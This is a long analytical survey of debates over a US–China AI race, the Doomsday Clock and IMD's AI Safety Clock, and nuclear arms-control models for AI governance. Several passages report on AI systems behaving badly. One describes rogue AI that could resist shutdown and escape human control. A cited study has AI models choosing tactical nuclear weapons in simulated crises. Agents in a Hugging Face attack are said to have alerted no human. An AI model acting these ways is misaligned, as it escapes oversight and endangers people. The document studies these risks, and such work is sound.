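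DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Sputnik led Congress to create NASA and fund science education. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that R1 proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's order.

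The word "race" also changed meaning under Trump. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Evidence that Beijing does not want AGI counts against the Biden administration's idea of a race to AGI. It has little bearing on Trump's race for customers, because Chinese companies plainly do compete for them.

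### What the documents support

Transformer mainly accuses technology companies of using China to promote policies that suited them anyway. Its clearest example is OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which by Transformer's count mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes the same submission in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), and the quotation supports Transformer's charge. The submission's first page describes a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission, as Abiri quotes it, refers more mildly to a "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle.

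Advertising against AI regulation has also explicitly invoked competition with China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, advertisements supporting a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI said that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

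Transformer is less exact about some older documents, though this doesn't affect the main argument. It quotes the 2021 commission only on China, but *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes a commission passage about cyberattacks and disinformation from "Russia, China, and others". Transformer also says the October 2022 export controls covered model weights. The title of that rule, which Triolo reproduces, refers to advanced computing, chip manufacturing and supercomputers, and the US government did not try to control weights until January 2025.

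These documents show what the companies asked for and the reason they gave, but not that the companies disbelieved that reason or that it worked. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, but the ban never became law. Companies that agree there is a race also want opposite policies on chips. Anthropic thinks the United States will win by denying them to China, while Nvidia thinks it will win by selling them there.

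Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh should not count as two independent sources, because Transformer's investigation draws on a paper he wrote with both the investigation's author and Transformer's editor. The article is more credible than most in one respect, because it names RAND and CSET, a Washington research centre, among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy and discloses that their funder, Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder.

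### A race with one runner

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing the US to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

This claim is narrower than the title of his paper suggests, because he does not dismiss AGI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he sets out what the winner-takes-all scenario assumes, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can eventually hold its lead indefinitely. He calls it "plausible" that AI development will reach such a point. The fiction is that China is already competing to get there first. He calls this fiction dangerous because such a lead may be possible, in which case persuading China to compete for it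 would be a serious mistake.

His evidence about China is clearest in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay he wrote with the independent researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt today's methods will be enough for AGI, and that there is no sign of Manhattan Project-style investment. They say the real race is between American companies, which cite the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. They also describe Chinese interest in cooperating on safety. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but those institutes' international network had left China out, and Washington had put a leading Beijing laboratory on its trade blacklist.

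Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the latest Five-Year Plan mentioned general AI and before the leak about the ambitions of DeepSeek's founder. Their description of the government has held up better than their headline about China as a whole. Americans are also not alone in describing a race, since Abiri finds officials and companies in both countries arguing that their side must outrun the other.

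### Race talk as an argument against regulation

Abiri leaves open whether the race is real and asks whether scrapping safety rules would help a country win it. He says the belief that it would, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three false promises: that a country can keep the lead it gains, that fewer rules mean faster innovation, and that the result is greater security.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, dropping safety rules to move a few months faster gains little, and the rules may never come back. But rapid catching up also weakens the case for national regulation. If American rules kept a dangerous capability off the market, a Chinese company might soon release something similar, possibly with weights that anyone could download. The figures therefore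 support international rules better than purely American ones.

His evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental law. He credits emissions standards with helping create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, and cites a review finding that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. He adds that companies invest more readily when they know what they are liable for. But car makers had years to adapt, and a safety test that delays a model by two months may matter more to a company whose lead is only three or four months.

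Abiri's argument is strongest on security, where he describes dangers that a country could suffer even if it led the field throughout. In the near term, weaker rules leave AI-assisted cyberattacks and mass disinformation unchecked. Later, small groups could get the help they need to make biological weapons, which once required a state laboratory. Finally, companies racing to AGI could deploy systems that nobody can control.

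His title plays on mutual assured destruction, in which each side's vulnerability gives it a reason not to attack. Under mutually assured deregulation, however, shared vulnerability does not restrain governments, because each thinks that holding back would leave it behind and still exposed to the same dangers.

### The costs of racing

Triolo argues that the winner-takes-all view has already done harm. He says that chip controls have disrupted companies such as Nvidia, Intel and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and have provoked Chinese restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals. He does not break down the dollar figure. He also objects that American policymakers weigh a speculative military danger but ignore AI's potential benefits for health care and clean energy, in China and elsewhere.

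Triolo is more worried that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there. He thinks the controls have also damaged safety work, because no international rules can succeed without Chinese companies and officials. He recalls that in 2017 Amodei, now a leading supporter of chip controls, warned that a race with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo proposes regular talks between the two governments on AGI, Chinese membership of the industry's safety bodies and open publication of model weights. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks. Open publication conflicts with his concern about terrorists, because they could download the weights too.

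The essay overstates its case in places. Triolo says that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with the Chinese military, but Anthropic reports that the military already uses DeepSeek's models. These statements could both be true, since the models are free to download, but a company's civilian aims do not stop the military from using its work. Triolo also expected American controls to keep tightening. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how, a few months later, the Trump administration again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 chip, which it had recently banned.

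Rendall and colleagues look further ahead, to the risks of a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. On its own, this is a weak argument against racing, because a country that stays out can also be overtaken. The argument is stronger if China competes because the United States is racing.

The second danger is war. An all-out race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating a launch. Secret cyberattacks would add to the danger, because a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that they had already disabled some of its forces.

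The third danger is loss of control. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race rewards whoever takes less care. Racing also takes time and money from safety research, and the secrecy that comes with it makes public debate harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns were running several of them. With many developers, the least cautious one sets the level of risk for everybody. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will release it (1 − 0.9^5).

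The second of the three dangers depends most on China taking part. American companies racing each other could lose control of a system even without a Chinese competitor.

### The criticism in China's official press

A Chinese version of the criticism, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) by the Brazilian sociologist Edemilson Paraná, appeared days after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. It ran in Beijing Review, a state-run English-language magazine that presents China's views to foreign readers.

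Paraná says that there is "a real technological rivalry", and that AI is now too important for either country to stop competing. But he objects that the word "race" hides how much AI depends on research, supply chains and companies that cross borders. He adds that the word serves American interests, and notes that OpenAI has called AI a race the United States "can and must win" when arguing about infrastructure and policy.

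He describes the result as something like a security dilemma. American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese progress as a reason for stronger restrictions. This escalation can happen even if neither government wants it. He concludes that the two countries need regular dialogue about incidents, misuse and the decisions that humans must make themselves.

Beijing has an obvious interest in publishing this argument, because it wants the chip controls lifted and they are harder to defend if American companies talked Washington into the race. The account is also uneven, because it examines how American companies use the language of competition but not how Chinese companies do. Still, Paraná concedes more to the other side than Ó hÉigeartaigh's title does, and his description of the escalation matches one from an American research firm with no loyalty to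 Beijing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China responds to American controls by looking for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

### What the critics leave standing

The story of a race could be true even though the companies have an interest in it, just as the critics could be right even though Nvidia and the Chinese government would gain if Washington gave up its export controls. The critics therefore have to rely on evidence of what China is doing. Their evidence is good on AGI but poor on almost everything else.

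China has a crash programme in chips and a military interest in AI, and its laboratories are close behind American ones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an essay arguing that Chinese laboratories would probably be well placed to follow if an American company built superintelligence. Its author doubts that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, and expects the rivalry to continue with no clear end.

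Aschenbrenner has a different defence. Situational Awareness is about what China could do once it recognised the importance of AGI, not about a race it had already joined. Evidence that Beijing was not pursuing AGI in 2025 does not refute that forecast. Governments also have to plan for what a rival could do.

But the United States could prepare for the Chinese bid that Aschenbrenner forecasts without announcing that one is under way. A state-led attempt would need a great deal of computing power in one place, and Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise it. American intelligence agencies could watch for that move while Washington concentrated on securing laboratories and on the safety talks.

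### Whether a fiction can make itself true

Most of these critics also argue that saying there is a race could start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, and Triolo already calls the idea a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The stag hunt described earlier shows how this could work. With those payoffs, a government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. If Beijing puts that chance at 50 per cent, it expects 1.5 points from holding back and 1.25 from racing, so it holds back. If American speeches and chip controls lower its estimate to 25 per cent, it expects 0.75 from holding back and about 0.88 from racing, so it races, even though it values AGI the same as before. In a prisoner's dilemma, race talk would make no difference, because each country would race whatever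 it believed about the other. Anyone who thinks that race talk is dangerous is therefore assuming that mutual restraint was possible.

There is some direct evidence of the effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One conversation proves little, but it suggests how talk of a race could strengthen the Chinese officials who want to go faster.

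American chip controls are better evidence for the argument, though they concern actions more than words. According to Triolo, even Eric Schmidt now basically admits that the controls sped up Chinese AI. China's big chip programmes began before the controls, however. Beijing would notice the controls, and the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres, even if no American official used the word "race". Gentler language would reassure China only if some of the policies changed too.

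The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a useful comparison. After Sputnik, many American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much one build-up caused the other. A critic in 1961 who called the gap a fiction would have been right, but could have inferred little from this about the arms race ten years later.

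In 2025 it was fair to call the claim that the Chinese state was racing to AGI a "fiction", and on present evidence it still is. The word never fit the rivalry in chips or military AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Beijing could also decide to race to AGI at any time, partly in response to Washington. If it did, the claim's American origin would no longer be a reason to doubt it, and American officials could not end the race just by ceasing to talk about it.

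In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern grants that the United States would probably reach AGI a year or two before China, since it is easy to win when only one side is racing. But if American racing had drawn China in, China would by then be trying to catch up. Gwern asks supporters of a race what they would do with that lead, and whether they would simply stand by while China caught up.

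## The Doomsday Clock and the AI clocks modelled on it

Critics worry that talk of an AI race could start one. Others want to alarm governments into slowing down, and they use another symbol from the nuclear age, a clock set close to midnight. The original Doomsday Clock dates from 1947, and AI is now one of the factors considered in setting it. In 2024 the Swiss business school IMD launched a clock modelled on it that covers only AI.

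### How scientists set the Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. The Bulletin introduced the Doomsday Clock two years later. Its *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that midnight stands for apocalypse and that the countdown imitates the one before a nuclear explosion. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board now sets the time each year. The board's members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, and consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

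Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, described the Board's methods in early 2026 in a debate with Liron Shapira (2026), host of the podcast Doom Debates. Specialists in each field write papers on the dangers they follow and present them to the whole Board. Holz said that in recent years the biologists have always given the most terrifying talk. The members ask whether the world has become safer or more dangerous over the past year and settle on a time by discussion, with "no math involved".

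| Year | Time to midnight | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance of the Clock |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | North Korean nuclear tests and climate change |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Little progress on existing dangers |
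| 2026 | 85 seconds | Growing hostility between the major powers |

### AI in the Clock's statements

AI was among the Bulletin's concerns by January 2024, according to Tech.co's *What Is the Doomsday Clock and How Is AI Impacting It?*. But the Board left the hands at 90 seconds to midnight that year, where it had put them in 2023 because of climate change and the war in Ukraine. In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, said the Bulletin was "not yet convinced" that AI threatened human existence, or that it was more than a tool people still controlled.

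In January 2026 the Board moved the hands four seconds closer to midnight. The press release, which ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026) reprints, lists AI as a major factor along with nuclear weapons, biological dangers and climate change. The statement itself puts most of the blame on political leaders, especially in Russia, China and the United States, for becoming more aggressive and letting cooperation collapse.

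A longer text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), sets out what worries the Board about AI:

- **Military use.** Armed forces are adopting AI for planning, logistics, cybersecurity and command. The Board considers logistics relatively harmless and worries most about decisions to use weapons.
- **Nuclear command.** The head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI may become part of the systems that advise the decision-maker. The Board thinks that relying too heavily on systems whose workings nobody can inspect would be dangerous even then.
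- **Pathogens.** Some researchers fear that people will use AI to design new germs.
- **Disinformation.** Fake videos and false claims make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

Neither text mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, or describes the United States and China as racing to build the most capable AI. The Board does use the term "arms race", but for nuclear weapons and weapons in space. It comes closest to discussing an AI race when it criticises President Trump for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, which it takes as a sign that the United States is putting innovation ahead of safety. It sees the same tendency in other major powers.

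The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' recommendations also concern what people might do with AI. It asks countries to reduce the chance that anyone will use AI to create biological threats, and asks the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command.

Press coverage gave AI more prominence. Mawson (2026) wrote in *'AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight'* that the rapid development and weaponisation of AI had helped to move the hands. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) put "unregulated AI" in its headline, and The Yeshiva World's *TICK TICK BOOM* singled out AI among the new technological threats. These reports are fair, since the Bulletin did name AI as a factor, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily think that the scientists had moved the hands because of a race to superintelligence.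 The Board does not say how much each cause contributed to the four-second change, so nobody outside it can tell whether the hands would have moved without AI.

The Bulletin's website covers the subject more widely than the Board's statement does. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, July 2026) reports on a meeting at the Vatican where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders called for a halt to the arms races in nuclear weapons and AI. John Mecklin also edited the Clock statement, but in this article he was reporting what others had said.

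Slovic and Lin take a view closer to the Board's in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They argue that existing AI could help cause a nuclear war by speeding up escalation, flooding leaders with information during a crisis and worsening their mental blind spots. Holz gave a similar warning in Seoul in September 2026, when the Bulletin received a peace prize. He said that governments that relied too much on AI in a crisis might act on its errors (The Korea Times, *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win*, 2026).

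IMD (2026) describes a study in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London placed leading AI models in simulated nuclear crises, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The result is a good reason not to let such models decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about the arrangement that Strategic Command describes, in which a person decides with AI advice, because the person can reject the advice. It is unclear, however, how often a frightened president with ten minutes to decide would do so.

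The Board's main worry about AI and nuclear weapons is therefore that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues instead fear that a superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless.

### The dispute over rogue AI

Shapira thinks there is roughly an even chance that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050. He complained to Holz that the Clock statement had never acknowledged this danger. Holz replied that the Board discusses it, that it is one reason the statement calls AI a growing concern, and that later statements would probably be more specific. When Shapira said that a reader would not learn this from the statement, Holz promised to reread it.

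The text supports Shapira. Holz said that the statement's references to regulation and guardrails were partly about keeping AI under control, and the Board criticises the loss of the executive order on AI safety. But the Board calls for "appropriate governance of AI" in a discussion of how to protect public debate from falsehoods. Neither text indicates that an AI system might resist being switched off.

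The omission is surprising because Holz shares much of the worry. He put the chance of rogue superintelligence by 2050 at 10 to 20 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. He thought the chance of civilisation ending from any cause within roughly a century was most likely 30 or 40 per cent, and said he would be shocked if it were below 20. Another member of the Board, Jon Wolfsthal, has endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity.

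Holz gave several reasons for the Board's caution. The Board tries to judge what has changed in the past year rather than to make projections. It can estimate nuclear risk from the near misses of the Cold War, whereas a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI. It also has to reduce everything to one number and a clear message. Finally, Holz doubts that the dangers can be separated. He asked whether nuclear weapons or AI would be to blame if an AI system in nuclear command wrongly detected an attack and started a war.

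These are reasonable grounds for not ranking rogue AI above nuclear war, but they do not explain leaving it out. The Board gave a full paragraph, and part of one of its four recommendations, to "mirror life", meaning bacteria that would be built from mirror-image molecules and that natural organisms might be unable to fight off. It warned about these bacteria although nobody has made one, so it could also warn about a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

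Shapira's larger claim is that AI is a unique danger. Countries have avoided catastrophe with nuclear weapons for decades and may do so again next year, he said, but a mistake with superintelligence would be permanent. Holz answered that this greatly understates the nuclear risk. He thinks humanity had a less than even chance of surviving the Cold War, and he expects an arms race among three powers to be less stable than one between two. Shapira agreed that most people underestimate nuclear risk. They still disagree about which danger is more urgent, but the statement could mention loss of control without resolving that disagreement.

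The Board published its statement six months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Holz has since spoken about AI more urgently. *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that he told American media on 25 September 2026 that AI was an extremely pressing threat. He also compared AI with the atomic bomb, saying that each was a new technology of extraordinary power. When the interviewer mentioned an estimate that AI had about a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, he said he was glad that the world could at last discuss such risks.

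For Holz, the comparison also concerns what scientists owe the public. He told Shapira that the Bulletin's founders had four fears in 1945: that other countries would build the bomb, that much more powerful fusion weapons would follow, that an arms race would begin, and that it would end in a nuclear world war. The first three came true within about a decade, but the fourth has not, which Holz attributes largely to luck. The founders were very good at foreseeing what engineers could build and how rivals would respond, but their record provides less evidence of how well scientists can foresee a final catastrophe.

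### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD uses its *AI Safety Clock* to evaluate the risk of "uncontrolled AGI", a danger that the Bulletin leaves out. The school defines uncontrolled AGI as a system that excels at cognitive tasks, works without supervision in many settings and can act on the physical world. Midnight is the point at which such a system could become dangerous to humanity.

IMD rates AI on three dimensions. *Sophistication* is how well it reasons and solves problems, *autonomy* is how far it can work without people, and *execution* is its ability to affect the world through robots, infrastructure, social networks or weapons. The school thinks the combination matters most. An AI that can spot a weakness in the financial markets does limited harm if it has to ask permission to trade, but could cause a crash if it can act alone. IMD also tracks laws and company safety policies, and says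 that good regulation could move the clock's hands back.

The school's evidence comes from a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with its researchers' own reading and the opinions of independent experts. The first four clock readings come from IMD (2025) and the fifth from the March 2026 update.

| Date | Time to midnight | Some of the reasons given |
|---|---|---|
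| September 2024 | 29 minutes | Rapid progress in language models |
| December 2024 | 26 minutes | First advances in AI agents, stronger Chinese models, closer ties between AI companies and armed forces |
| February 2025 | 24 minutes | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek's, American deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 minutes | GPT-5, agents in large companies, more military AI |
| March 2026 | 18 minutes | Agents in everyday software, AI in robots, infrastructure and weapons |

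IMD's website still gave the time as 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026.

IMD treats US–China rivalry as one of the factors that move its clock closer to midnight. After the clock moved in February 2025, the school's president, David Bach, said that AI had become "a geopolitical arms race" and that safety suffers when speed and dominance come first. The September 2025 update mentions the White House's AI Action Plan and a Chinese military parade with AI-powered drones. In March 2026 IMD described a "hardware arms race", in which Washington had blocked sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China and Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

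The same update counts Chinese technical progress as a source of risk. It cites DeepSeek's cheap V3.2 model and reports that developers were downloading more open models from China than from any other country. But the chip rivalry and Chinese progress may affect risk in opposite ways. If the American ban slows Chinese laboratories, Anthropic would say that this makes the world safer, while Triolo would say that it makes cooperation on safety harder. IMD does not say which effect it expects to be larger, or how much either of them moved the clock's hands.

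Some of the material in the update has no obvious connection with uncontrolled AGI, such as job cuts at the payments company Block and a United Nations finding that automation threatens a larger share of women's jobs than men's.

The clock's funding has also drawn criticism. The money came from what IMD called its TONOMUS Global Center. TONOMUS is a subsidiary of NEOM, the city that Saudi Arabia has been trying to build in the desert. Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* reported in 2024 that TONOMUS money supported the professorship of the clock's creator, Michael Wade. IMD said in 2025 that its published views were not necessarily those of TONOMUS, and its March 2026 update does not mention the company. Saudi Arabia has a stake in AI, and the update notes that Washington had approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United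 Arab Emirates. But it is unclear whether a Saudi sponsor would want the clock set closer to midnight or further from it.

Gizmodo also argued that fear of an all-powerful AI is a form of advertising, which excites people about the technology and distracts them from harms it already causes, such as fake nude images and badly paid training work. The advertising claim has become less convincing since the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the article's complaint that nobody can tell how IMD arrives at its number has held up better.

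### What a clock can measure

A thermometer has a unit, and two people who use it properly will get the same reading. The clocks have neither of these virtues.

Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the first Doomsday Clock for the Bulletin's cover, put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she thought it looked good. All later settings are adjustments from that starting point. The Clock stood at 17 minutes in 1991 and 85 seconds in 2026, a twelvefold difference, but the Bulletin does not claim that the danger is now 12 times as great. If the danger did scale that way, Holz's estimate of 30 or 40 per cent for today would imply about 3 per cent for 1991. The Clock is not evidence for that figure, though it might be correct.

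The size of the Doomsday Clock's moves has also changed. Between 1947 and 1953 the hands moved five minutes. The two most recent moves were one second and four seconds, partly because the clock is already so close to midnight. The four-second move in 2026 may represent as much bad news as several minutes did in the Cold War, or much less. The people who set the clock and the risks they consider have changed as well. Until 1973 the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands, and climate change became part of the assessment only in 2007.

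A yearly reading can also miss the worst moments. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the hands stood at seven minutes to midnight, and they next moved in 1963, back to 12. Holz says that people who took part in the crisis compared its outcome to a coin toss. The Clock's supporters could reply that it tracks underlying conditions rather than single crises, and the two superpowers did set up a hotline and agree to a partial ban on nuclear tests after the crisis. If so, the Clock cannot show how close the world is to catastrophe on a particular day, though most people read it that way.

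Holz would like a firmer basis and has been working on what he calls a doomsday equation, which would assign a probability to each danger and account for how one danger makes another worse. He has found that even weak links between dangers change the result drastically. Suppose, for illustration, that four dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation in a given period. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 19 per cent. If one of the four is AI, and it doubles the chance of each of the others, the total rises to about 31 per cent. AI is therefore not a minor concern just because the Board treats it as something that makes other dangers worse.

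Shapira suggested that the Bulletin publish a table that translates clock times into probabilities, and Holz liked the idea. The table would make the Clock more useful, because people can reason from a probability in a way that they cannot from 85 seconds. At the event in Seoul, the Harvard physicist Avi Loeb remarked that nobody would cross a street with a 10 per cent chance of being run over. However, a published probability would be much easier to attack, and members who agree that the world has become more dangerous might never agree on a percentage.

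IMD claims more precision than the Bulletin does. It dismisses most predictions about AGI as subjective opinions and calls its own approach more rigorous, partly because research shows that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. But that research concerns questions that have an answer, such as the weight of an ox or next year's inflation rate, whereas no later event could show that the correct clock reading in March 2026 was 15 minutes rather than 18.

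The school has also not published a rule for turning its evidence into minutes, so nobody outside IMD can tell how many minutes a new language model counts for, or whether a strict European law offsets a fleet of armed drones. Following 3,470 news feeds does not solve this, because the feeds will carry more stories about AI as companies sell more of it, whether or not it is becoming harder to control.

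Any date extrapolated from IMD's clock depends on where IMD first set the hands, because the minutes are not real units of time. The hands moved 11 minutes in 18 months, and at that speed they would reach midnight around the end of summer 2028. If IMD had started the clock at 59 minutes to midnight and made the same moves, the same calculation would give 2032. Some AI researchers expect superintelligence in about 2028, but the clock is not evidence for their forecast. IMD says that it is not trying to predict uncontrolled AGI, and compares doing so to a bet on a lottery that may have no tickets.

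The two clocks cannot be compared with each other either. IMD's clock, at 18 minutes, is further from midnight than the Doomsday Clock has ever been, even in 1991 as the Cold War was ending. Taken literally, this would mean that uncontrolled AGI is now a more distant danger than nuclear war was then, which nobody at IMD believes. The clocks also define midnight differently, as the catastrophe itself for the Bulletin and as the point at which a catastrophe becomes possible for IMD. If a minute meant the same on both clocks, the same level of danger should therefore put IMD's clock closer to midnight.

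### Whether the warnings lead to action

The Bulletin defends the Clock by saying that it is not meant to be a measuring instrument. Its chief executive, Alexandra Bell, said in Seoul that the Clock assesses present conditions and warns people that they can still act. She called the remaining time "a lifeline, a ladder, a way out". Journalists often describe the Clock differently. Salon (2026), for example, described it as an attempt to gauge how likely a global catastrophe is.

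Bell's answer deals with people who read the clock as predicting a date, but the Bulletin also says that the world is closer to catastrophe than at any time since 1947. That is a factual claim about danger in 2026 compared with danger in 1953 or 1983, and historians and physicists can reasonably ask for the evidence. The Bulletin gives a good deal of evidence on nuclear weapons, including three conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers, but much less on AI.

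The Clock has had little visible success as a call to action over the past two years. In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin complains that the major powers did the opposite of what it had urged in 2025. It also warned that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was about to expire. The treaty lapsed nine days later, and Holz told Shapira that most people did not notice. The Clock may still have had an effect, since governments might have behaved even worse without it. Ban Ki-moon, the former United Nations secretary-general, calls it a global benchmark, and it puts nuclear risk in the news every January.

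Studies of health campaigns have generally found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people what they can do, such as call a helpline printed on a cigarette packet. The Bulletin recommends specific steps, mostly to presidents and legislators, and asks citizens to insist on them. IMD's March 2026 update ends with signals to watch for, such as AI agents that operate across several organisations with little supervision, but doesn't suggest anything readers can do about them.

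Other warnings about AI seem to have had more effect. *AI safety warnings finally heard* (Shapshak, 2026) argues that in September 2026 the industry moved from voicing fears to acting on them. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and a senior safety researcher there publicly agreed with him. Amodei's essay followed, and the heads of several rival companies supported his plan for outside evaluators. The article is an opinion column, and the companies had so far promised more than they had done. Still, these warnings had an advantage over a symbolic clock because they came from people who were building the technology, soon after a real attack.

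*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), an essay by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, uses the clock only in its title and gives no reading. Tang argues for shared international rules rather than voluntary promises, because a company that stops first lets a less careful rival pull ahead. The essay notes that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support cooperation on the pace of development. Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Companies changed their refrigerants once the treaty had set an end date.

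The ozone treaty is a hopeful precedent, but ozone was an easier case than superintelligence. Manufacturers could develop substitutes that kept food just as cold, so countries lost very little by giving up the old chemicals. If a government believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, it has no known substitute to turn to.

Until such rules exist, Tang also advises individuals to use small AI models for everyday tasks, stay free to switch suppliers, and make sure that more than one person is watching wherever AI agents work. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human, so the last suggestion is useful to any company that uses agents, though it would do little to slow a contest between Washington and Beijing.

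## Nuclear arms control as a model for US–China talks on AI

A treaty might slow that contest, and people designing one often start from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Many conclude that a particular nuclear institution would not suit AI, which Hatz considers a useful finding in itself. Others use the history to show that governments have taken radical proposals seriously before. In 1946 the United States offered to put all dangerous nuclear work, including its own, under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused because, according to one study in the survey, it saw the plan as an attempt to keep the Americans ahead.

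### What writers borrow

Many writers propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers and leave cameras running to check that none of it goes missing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) borrow heavily from the IAEA in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and count more than 700 facilities that the agency monitors.

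An AI agency would need to track something as reliably as nuclear inspectors track uranium, and Hatz found that most writers doubt software can be tracked that way. It would also need a way to enforce its rules against the strongest countries. The IAEA can't punish a country itself and can only report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An agency with the same design could police other countries but not these two.

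The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is a bargain. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament and not to pass the weapons on. The other members promised not to acquire them, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty has 191 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons without joining, and North Korea tested its first after leaving.

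"Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's survey, proposes a similar bargain over AI. Countries that regulated their most advanced AI would share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to countries that refused. Critics say such a club would divide the world into AI haves and have-nots, a complaint they also make about the nuclear treaty. According to another work in the survey, the nuclear bargain became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping the weapons from everyone else. Washington and Beijing have not reached a comparable understanding about AI.

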